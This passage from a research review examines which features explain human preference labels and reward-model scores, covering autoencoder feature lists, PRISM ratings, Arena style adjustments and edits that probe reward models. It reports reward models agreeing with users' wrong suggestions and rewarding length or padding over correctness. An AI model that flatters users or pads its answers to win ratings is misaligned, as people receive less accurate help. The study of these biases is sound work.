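| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% | 12 of 25 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% | 15 of 24 |

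On average, the 32 features reached an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model reached 0.766. The features captured 67 percent of the reward model's gain over guessing (the average of the five shares) and 84 percent of the full embeddings' gain.

The 93 percent on Arena is high largely because the reward model performed poorly there, so it supports a short list less strongly than it appears to. The features predicted Reddit's labels slightly better than Arena's, but their share was much lower on Reddit because the reward model did much better there.

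The list misses about a third of the reward model's gain. Most of this loss came before the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to 32 features, since the regression on all 1,536 numbers also captured only 77 percent of the gain. Either the embeddings left out things that raters cared about, or a weighted sum couldn't make use of them.

Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose that on every pair, each rater has a 75 percent chance of picking the response that most raters would pick. Even the best possible predictor, which always chooses the majority's response, would get a quarter of the labels wrong. A list of features that got 70 percent right would therefore achieve 20 of the 25 percentage points available above guessing. This is why Movva and colleagues compare their list with a reward model and not with perfect prediction. But the reward model's score is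 only a lower bound on that limit, and the list's share of the achievable gain might be smaller when measured against a better reward model. Making the reward model larger made almost no difference, at least on Community Alignment, where a version with eight billion parameters predicted 68.7 percent of the labels and the smaller one 68.6 percent.

Labels from language models help show whether human inconsistency is the main limit on prediction. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three language models judge 27,734 pairs from Arena, Community Alignment and PRISM. An autoencoder with the same design, 32 features and about four active, gave AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. The researchers also trained a neural network on the judges' choices and summarized its internal activity in 32 features, which reached 0.81 to 0.84. The unsupervised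 list therefore captured less than half of the possible gain over chance, and human inconsistency could not explain the shortfall. Both methods started from embeddings by the same model, but the network also had the prompt, and the effect of a feature in it could depend on the prompt or on other features, whereas a weighted sum gives each feature the same weight for every pair.

The features that predicted the labels better were hard for people to understand. Wedgwood and colleagues obtained reliable descriptions for 18 of the 32 features on the unsupervised list, but for no more than 6 of the 32 drawn from the neural network. A short list is evidence about cues only if a rater could notice each item on it. Shortness alone is not enough, because a reward model's score is itself a one-item list that predicts the labels exactly as well as the reward model does.

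The same issue probably explains why a short list of features predicts the labels in HH-RLHF well in one study and much less well in another. The 23 features that Sharma and colleagues used nearly matched a large preference model, while the 32 features of Movva and colleagues captured less than a third of their reward model's gain. The studies used different selections from the dataset and different measures of success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But GPT-4 compared the full text of both responses, along with the prompt, to judge which was more relevant or more truthful, whereas the autoencoder had only the difference between two embeddings. A short list can predict HH-RLHF labels well if it includes broad verdicts like these, but the lists of concrete features found so far, such as asking a clarifying question, leave most of the preferences unexplained.

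### The same feature with opposite effects

Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so each dataset has its own list of features. Direct, relevant answers won more often in almost every dataset, as did answers with structured formatting. Most other preferences appeared in only one dataset, and some reversed between datasets.

The researchers had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each dataset on the same features. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but hurt in PRISM, where people talked with chatbots about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. Arena users strongly disliked refusals, but in HH-RLHF, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. Findeis and colleagues found a similar reversal with one of their principles,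 which favors neutrality over providing information. Where it applied, it matched 58 percent of the choices in PRISM and 41 percent on Arena.

Some of these differences come from the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or thrift. PRISM raters may care just as much about thrift, but their labels would hardly show it.

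The number of features that predict the labels is also a poor measure of how many things raters care about. It was 29 in Community Alignment and 7 on Arena, but Community Alignment was the largest dataset, and more data makes smaller effects statistically detectable. The researchers also estimated each effect separately, controlling only for length, so the same preference can be counted several times when features overlap. For example, "refuses user's request" and a feature for cautious, noncommittal answers both have large negative effects on Arena, and many refusals are cautious and noncommittal.

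Developers often train one reward model on several datasets combined, so a feature that raters favor in one dataset and disfavor in another may end up with almost no weight.

The effect of a feature can also change within a dataset. Sharma and colleagues had found agreement with the user to be among the most predictive features of HH-RLHF. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) recorded how strongly each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was positive in all three. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF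 and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A regression with one weight for agreement would average over these cases and would not show how the effect depends on whether the user was right.

### Differences between raters

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varied from rater to rater. Raters differed most in whether they wanted paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, and the average weight on paragraphs was −0.37. But individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, which implies that about 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs. The next most variable features had standard deviations about half as large. One of them was mentions of environmental sustainability, whose weight also differed by country and political views.

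The five features that varied least included food, the outdoors and money. Their average weights and standard deviations were all close to zero, which suggests that few raters cared about them either way.

To allow for individual taste, the researchers used up to 16 of a person's conversations to learn that person's own weight on paragraphs and lists, the feature people disagreed about most. They used everyone else's average weights for the other features. This raised the AUC on the person's other conversations by at most about 1 percent, so individual differences on this feature explain little of what the list fails to predict.

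### Changing a thousand labels

The features can be useful to a developer even if they reveal little about how raters think. On Arena, one feature identified pairs where one response refused an unsafe request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which requires a reward model to pick the best of several responses. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on other subjects, including math and following instructions, did not change detectably.

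The original score was far below chance, so the first reward model had learned to prefer the wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that reward models pick up this feature, since changing the labels changed what the model learned. It is weaker evidence that the second model understood safety. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that apologetic words such as "sorry" are strongly associated with the correct response in the safety part of RewardBench 2, so a reward model that had merely stopped penalizing apologies would also have scored better.

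The same 1,000 labels affect Arena's ratings, which people use to compare AI systems. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels and recalculated the ratings, those of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A model rated 50 points above another has a 57 percent chance of beating it.

### From a short list to few cues

Movva and colleagues set the number of active features per pair to four, so it doesn't measure how many cues a judgment rests on. They chose four, and a list of 32 features, after finding that larger numbers gave more redundant and less interpretable features and hardly improved prediction. This is some evidence that the embeddings contain few distinct, nameable differences between responses. Raters could have noticed more, because an embedding loses detail when it compresses a whole response into 1,536 numbers. Movva and colleagues suggest that datasets with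 longer responses may need more active features, and that more varied datasets may need a longer list.

They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Wedgwood and colleagues did the same, explaining that correctness would probably decide most of those comparisons and that their methods would be unlikely to detect it. For example, two solutions to 17 × 24 that differ only in their final answers, 408 and 418, may have almost the same embedding, even though only 408 is correct. The share of labels that these lists predict therefore applies to requests where style and emphasis matter most. On the full range of requests, a list without correctness would probably predict a smaller share.

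A feature with a large effect may not be what raters responded to. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The examples suggest that raters probably objected to answers that were beside the point. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or buying secondhand to protect the environment. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since about three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalize sustainability in general, including when a user asks about it.

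The best evidence that the features match what raters noticed comes from explanations that some raters wrote. On 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model checked whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4 percent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is large, but the high rate for inactive features suggests that many matches were loose. The active features are also by design the main differences between the responses, so raters who described those differences would often match one, regardless of what decided their choice. About 40 percent of the explanations mentioned none of the four active features, and some of these gave reasons that are not on the list, such as covering the widest range of interesting content.

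Ravuru and Srivastava counted surface features without fixing the number in advance. They had a language model propose patterns that a program can check, such as more than three bullet points, and kept those that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. They did this separately for each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, and kept 195 patterns for Ties, 163 for Focus, 61 for Safety, 4 for Math and 3 for Factuality. Some patterns overlap, so these are not counts of separate cues. The patterns for Focus, for example, include both "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words".

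In the remaining subset, Precise IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns predicted the label. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the subset has no surface signal or has one that their patterns cannot capture. Fixed patterns would probably miss a signal here because the instructions change from prompt to prompt. If one prompt asks for fewer than 50 words and another for at least 300, word count can decide both comparisons, but it favors the shorter response in the first and the longer one in the second. A rater could decide every such comparison by word count alone, yet word count would not predict the label in a regression that gave it one fixed weight.

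## What raters reward compared with what they say they value

Preference labels show which features preferred responses tended to have, but not whether people wanted those features. Participants in the PRISM dataset said what they valued in an AI response before rating any, so Chen and colleagues could compare these stated priorities with the scores people later gave.

### Stated priorities and text features

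In late 2023, PRISM participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important various qualities of an AI response were to them. Chen and colleagues used seven of the eight sliders. Being helpful and relevant had the highest average rating, at 89.6, followed by being factual and informative, at 88.7. Reflecting the participant's own values had the lowest, at 54.2. Because many people rated several qualities near the top of the scale, the researchers worked mainly with relative priorities, meaning how far each rating was above or below that person's own average.

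Each participant then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers, with a median length of 57 words. Scores for answers to the same message typically spanned 52 points.

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven to match the seven sliders, but these measures are crude. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalized words. For helpfulness, they measured how similar the response was to the prompt, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases. A response can score high on these measures without being true, helpful or safe. The other five features, which no slider covered, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals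 or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

score = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect.

The conversation effect controls for differences between prompts and between generous and strict raters. The model effect controls for the general popularity of the model that wrote the response, and the position effect controls for where the response appeared on the screen.

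Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. The figure was 3.69 for similarity to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average.

Response length carried more weight when the prompt was long. In conversations about controversial topics, its weight was 1.68 points higher than in those where participants could talk about anything, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was about 1.2 points smaller.

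### How much the features explain

Features with large weights can still add little to the accuracy of predictions. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5 percent of the variance in scores within conversations. Adding the seven designed features raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1 percent. Adding all twelve raised it to 25.6 percent, a gain of 6.1 percentage points that left about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

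The 6.1 points may understate the role of the features. If people like a model because it writes detailed answers, the regression can attribute their preference for detail to the model's identity.

In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two responses from the same model, which avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turns to predict which of the two a participant would prefer. They were right for 54.8 percent of 17,908 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Two responses from one model tend to be more alike than responses from different models, so their features differ less and are less useful for prediction.

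These small gains count against the claim that a short list of surface features predicts people's judgments well. A few features have clearly larger weights than the rest, but even together they leave most of the variation unexplained. Raters could still be using only a few cues, since some of the unexplained variation may come from a cue the regression leaves out, such as whether a response is true.

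Differences between people explain some of the variation, but they are hard to use for prediction. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter responses, other things equal. But most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. A weighted sum of features predicted 65.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly, and adding the most useful personal information raised that by only 0.13 percentage points. Using a model that allows features to interact raised it by 1.11 points without any personal information.

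### Whether people reward what they put first

Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign, using their text measures, that people who say they value a quality such as factuality more also give it more weight when they score responses. On average, when a rater's relative priority was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching feature differed by only 0.09 rating points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

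However, the text measures barely matched what participants perceived. After each conversation, participants rated their preferred opening response on the same seven qualities. Responses with more numbers and capitalized words did not seem noticeably more factual to them, but longer responses did. Participants tended to rate responses with lists and headings as more helpful, and refusals as less helpful. These associations were weak, and participants gave the ratings after making their choice, so a general liking for the response may have influenced the ratings.

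The researchers therefore also measured each quality using other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. By this measure, people did reward what they said they valued. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure, the average change in weight was 0.85 for other people's perceptions and 0.00 for the text measures. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as factuality with creativity, the effect disappeared.

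This is reasonable but indirect evidence that the sliders captured something real about raters' preferences. The study covered only 21 models, and those that people perceived as strong on one quality usually seemed strong to them on the others too (average correlation 0.92). When Chen and colleagues removed this shared component, stated priorities still predicted ratings, though less strongly.

Participants also commented on length, which the sliders did not cover. In free-text comments, at least 24 percent of them asked for a longer or more detailed response, and at least 7 percent asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, since the keyword rules used to find these requests missed about four in five. Participants who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities on the sliders did not predict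 this weight. Part of the gap between stated and rewarded features therefore exists because the questionnaire did not ask about length.

### Length and formatting in public votes

Sites that rank AI systems by user votes met the same issue earlier. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for Chatbot Arena, the site now called Arena. The ordinary ranking fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each AI system has one strength. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added weights for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists:

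P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ weight × style difference).

Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three features had a weight above 0.031. Without length in the model, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

Arena later added emoji and tone to the adjustment, and found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it went back to the unadjusted ranking for AI search in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

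Raw win rates can make length look like a strong influence on votes. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which uses votes from the company's own chat application, a response 2,000 tokens (word pieces) shorter than the competing response won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Responses that took longer to load also did better, either because users took the wait as a sign of careful thought or because the slower systems gave better answers.

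The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 votes and 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous AI systems. It measures formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, defined as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens.

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raised an answer's odds of winning. All three columns control for which model wrote each answer.

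| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With all measured features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | | | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | 16.8% |

Almost all of the association between lists and winning disappears once the model includes the features that usually accompany lists, although lists look important when tested alone. Bold text and vocabulary variety retain their associations best, but their effects on any single vote are small. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an 11 percent increase in the odds raises one answer's chance from 50 to 52.6 percent, and a 16.8 percent increase raises it to 53.9 percent.

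Much of the apparent effect of style came from differences between AI models. Before the researchers adjusted for which model wrote each answer, bold text was associated with a 29.1 percent increase in the odds that users preferred an answer, and vocabulary variety with a 32.3 percent increase. Longer sentences appeared to raise the odds by 23.7 percent, but the adjustment reduced this to a statistically insignificant 2.3 percent. Users apparently preferred the models that wrote long sentences rather than the long sentences themselves.

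As in PRISM, the extra features hardly improved prediction. A model using only formatting matched 63.5 percent of the votes it was fitted to, and adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2 percent.

A single fixed weight for length would also be misleading. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent, compared with 6.3 percent among longer ones. This may help explain why length mattered so much in PRISM, where the typical response was only a few sentences long. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that quality scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive.

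### Clinicians

Even experts appear to respond to presentation. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who put their own medical questions to pairs of AI systems. Preferred responses had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length no longer had a statistically significant effect in a statistical model that included formatting and the identity of the AI system, but bold text made a response more likely to be preferred and lists made it less likely.

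Wu and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that length contributes little once other factors are taken into account. The estimated effect of length was positive, with a margin of error that runs from a slight reduction in the odds to a 38 percent increase per standard deviation. The result for lists is also fragile, because lists and bold text often appear together and a model can easily overestimate the effect of one and underestimate the other.

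Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their preferences. About a third of these reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician preferred an answer because the other had invented a feature of a tissue sample, an error that counting headings or words would not reveal. These shares are only a rough guide to what decided the choices, because fewer than a tenth of votes came with a reason and people do not always report their reasons reliably.

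The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each comparison. Two responses of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which most people need about five minutes to read. Unless they had already read much of the text as it appeared on the screen, many clinicians must have skimmed, and bold text is easy to notice when skimming.

### Why the votes cannot separate style from quality

Better AI systems may also write longer and better-formatted answers. In the Compar:IA data, models that used more bold text, lists and headers on average tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Users may have rewarded the formatting, or these models may have given better answers, or both.

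Controlling for which model wrote each answer removes only part of this problem, because one model's answers also vary in quality. Suppose a model sometimes works through a problem in 300 words and is right 80 percent of the time, and sometimes gives a quick answer in 100 words and is right 40 percent of the time. Raters compare one answer of each kind, choose the correct one if only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. They will pick the longer answer 70 percent of the time even though they ignore length.

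The same objection applies to the PRISM pairs from a single model. Longer responses scored higher there, by 1.84 points per standard deviation, so the preference for length does not come only from a preference for certain models. But the longer response may have been more complete, since a length limit cut off many PRISM responses and 12.9 percent ended mid-sentence.

Adjusting for style can also remove quality from a ranking. If users want detailed explanations and one model provides them, adjusting for length takes away some of the credit the model deserves. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with tests of AI capability that don't depend on user votes. The unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for all measured features lowered it to 0.635. Neither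 change is statistically clear, but the results don't support the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better. Users may also want things that capability tests don't measure.

### What randomized edits would show

An experiment could show whether formatting itself changes votes. Researchers would make two versions of an answer, one with bold text and one without, and randomly assign which one each rater compares with the same rival answer. Because the wording is identical, any difference in win rate would come from the bold text. The experiment would need about 12,000 votes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50 to 52.6 percent, which is less than a tenth of the votes in the Compar:IA data. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in 2026.

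Length is harder to change by itself, because extra words either add information or repeat it. Researchers could compare three longer versions of an answer, one with useful detail, one with repetition and one with plausible but false detail. If raters reward only the useful detail, their apparent preference for length is a preference for content. If they reward repetition too, they are responding to length itself. If they reward false detail as much as true detail, they want information but aren't checking whether it is accurate.

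The closest human experiment measured confidence instead of preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiment on length, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how certain it sounded.

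Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is good evidence that length can affect how correct an answer seems, especially to people who can't check it. The longer explanations may have contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition alone would have the same effect. It also doesn't show how much this confidence would affect a choice between two responses.

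Other experiments deliberately vary the quality of the answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) used answers with planted flaws and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Evaluators may have missed the factual errors, which take longer to check. But a very short answer may lack information that people need, so preferring a longer answer with one mistake can be reasonable.

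In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys preferred the document with the higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time. This result shows that experts can recognize better work, but the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality, since instructions to write a better document may also produce a longer one.

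### Two explanations of the gap

Surface cues may sway raters because they see length and formatting before they check any facts. The findings of Steyvers and colleagues fit this explanation. So does a pattern in Compar:IA, where bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8 percent when users voted after one message but only 3.1 percent when they voted after several. Users who continue a conversation learn more about each model and may rely less on how its answers look. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ from the rest in what they ask or how they judge.

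Alternatively, length and structure may be what people mean by words such as "helpful". Readers find an answer more helpful when it adds an example, fills in a missing step, or has a heading that leads them to the right part. Someone who says they value helpfulness and then scores a longer, well-organized answer higher has not contradicted themselves. Formatting can also help readers remember and apply what they read, as headings, emphasis and similar signals did in a meta-analysis of 103 studies cited by Zilinskas and colleagues.

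Chen and colleagues found no sign that people who give factuality a higher priority reward length more, as we would expect if people used length to judge whether a response is "factual and informative". A priority one standard deviation higher was associated with a difference of −0.03 points in the weight on length (standard error 0.36). For helpfulness and the weight on lists and headings, the estimate was 0.35 (standard error 0.29). These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Because they depend on differences between people, they also can't be used to detect a link between length and factuality that everyone shares.

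Both explanations may be true of the same rater. Someone who can't check a medical claim may expect a more detailed answer to be better informed, and may usually be right, but the same expectation will lead them to reward padding. Removing the effect of length from the labels would help a developer if raters are rewarding padding, but it would discard part of what raters wanted if they are rewarding useful detail.

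## Which features trained reward models respond to

A reward model can rely on different cues than the raters whose labels trained it did. It is also easier to study than the raters, because a researcher can have it score thousands of edited responses and can read and change the intermediate values it computes.

Researchers have four main ways to find out which features a reward model uses. They can change one feature of a response and compare the scores, look for the feature in the model's internal activations with a linear probe, divide a score among features with an attribution method, or build the model so that its score is a sum over features people can name.

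### Changing one feature of a response

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with edits. Three models from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI were recent and scored near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test length, the researchers took grade-school math problems and had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each, both about 180 words long. They then had it expand the correct solution to 477 words on average. If length makes no difference, a reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often before and after the expansion. The last column shows the result after a correction described below.

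| Reward model | Preferred the short correct solution | Preferred the long correct solution | Long solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and favored the longer text. The four newer models penalized length, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Part of the penalty may be justified, because a language model can introduce mistakes when it pads a solution to nearly three times its length.

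The same four models still tended to score longer responses higher on the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This may be because better responses to these prompts are longer. A single figure for a model's "length bias" would be misleading, as it was for human votes.

Another edit put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. With this edit, the models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also penalized hedging when the answer was wrong and the doubt was justified. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version less than 1 percent of the time.

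In the agreement test, the user suggested an answer in a line added to the question. The test used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

Editing a text and scoring it again gives direct evidence of whether the edit changes the score. But this method covers only the features a researcher thought to test, and editing one feature often changes others.

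### Finding and removing a direction inside the model

A reward model turns each response into an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers, before its last layer computes the score. A linear probe looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to a feature. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations of the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then removed it from the activation h of every response:

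h′ = h − (p · h) p.

In the common design, the score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, r = w · h. The corrected score is then

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

p · h measures how strongly the verbose direction is present in a response, and w · p measures how much the last layer rewards it. If w · p is 0.5, a response loses 2 points when p · h is 4 and half a point when p · h is 1. The correction works like an ordinary length penalty, except that it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of a word count. If the model penalizes verbosity, w · p is negative and the correction adds points.

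A direction corresponding to a feature can be found in a reward model's activations even if the score does not depend on it. Removing the direction tests whether the score does. In Skywork-Llama-8B, a classifier could separate long from short solutions almost perfectly using the activations (an AUC of 0.999), but removing the length direction raised accuracy on long solutions by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

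The removal worked well for several biases. It closed most of the gap between long and short solutions in four of the five models and cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. Results were mixed for position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its place in a list of options. On math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the removal, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed near 7.6.

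Applying all the corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench 2. The benefits were sometimes small too. When the models had to pick the best of 64 answers to a math problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In another test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because the Llama model's preference for confidence already depended on whether the answer was right.

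The models' bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to correct. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But it also cut acceptance of correct suggestions from 57.0 to 16.8 percent on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the direction raised acceptance of wrong suggestions on math questions from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and lowered acceptance of correct ones from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

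The corrected score subtracts the same amount from two responses that agree with the user equally strongly, whether or not the user is right. A better correction would need a direction in the activations that separates justified from unjustified agreement, and the models seem to have no clear one. A classifier that used the activations to distinguish the two reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long solutions from short ones. The models would have to combine two judgments, whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is true, and no single fixed weight can do that.

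### Dividing a score among features

Attribution methods start from a score the model has already given and split it among the features of the response. The best-known ones use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The method adds features one at a time, records how much the score changes when a given feature joins, and averages that change over all the orders in which the features could join. With two features, the share of feature 1 is

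½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)],

where v is the score when the method knows only the features in brackets. A reward model can't score a response that has no length, so the method has to fill in the missing features somehow, and the result depends on how it does so.

Suppose response length and the number of examples have a correlation of 0.9, and a response is two standard deviations above average on both. Suppose also that the reward model's score equals length, measured in standard deviations above average, so the number of examples has no effect on the score.

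If the method fills in a missing feature with its overall average, v(examples) is 0, so length gets a share of 2 and examples get 0. If the method instead fills in the value expected given the known feature, a response with many examples has an expected length of 0.9 × 2, so v(examples) is 1.8. Length then gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1, and examples get ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9, which is 45 percent of the credit even though the model ignores examples.

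Using the overall average avoids this but solves only part of the problem. If another reward model's score equals the number of examples, the shares are 0 for length and 2 for examples, the reverse of before. Yet if the features follow a normal distribution, the formula for correlated scores given earlier implies that the two models favor the same response in about 86 percent of pairs, or about 95 percent with a correlation of 0.99. Noisy labels may barely favor one model over the other, so training could produce either model or any mixture of the two, and the attribution would then depend on chance in training.

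*Preference learning in shades of gray* uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to estimate how much each word contributes to a reward model's score. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the preferred response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. "Alcohol" received the most credit, at 0.72. The adjacent words "using" and "mindfulness" received 0.29 each, and "deep" and "breaths" received 0.20 each. The tool probably scored neighboring words as a unit and split the credit evenly, since "using" is unlikely to have raised the score on its own. LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of slightly altered versions of the text, ranked "calm" first instead of "alcohol".

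The paper also added features to reward models trained on HH-RLHF to measure how much the features helped. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77 with response length, 0.80 with a toxicity score, 0.76 with a refusal indicator and 0.79 with similarity to the prompt. With all four, it reached 0.84. The paper concludes that features with weak individual effects matter through their interactions.

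Combining the four features clearly helped, but the joint gain was 0.10, while the separate gains add up to 0.16. The features therefore probably overlap, although gains also become harder to achieve as the AUC rises. These figures don't show that the features interact, since features that worked mainly in combination should add more together than separately.

The evidence that each feature is weak by itself is also incomplete. The paper compared the prompt similarity of all preferred responses with that of all rejected ones and found nearly identical distributions. But suppose the preferred response scores 0.81 and the rejected one 0.80 on one prompt, and they score 0.41 and 0.40 on another. The two distributions would look almost the same, even though similarity predicts both labels.

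### Reward models built from named features

Researchers can also place a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that the score comes directly from its features and needs no attribution afterwards. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, discarded the later layers, and computed the score as

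r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where z is the strength of each feature in the response and w is its weight. They then trained the weights and the earlier layers on ordinary preference pairs. The version built from a three-billion-parameter model has about 49,000 features, of which 144 are active for any response.

The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier conventional Skywork model. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Readable features therefore didn't reduce accuracy compared with reward models of that generation, though the newer Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues tested, scores 89.4.

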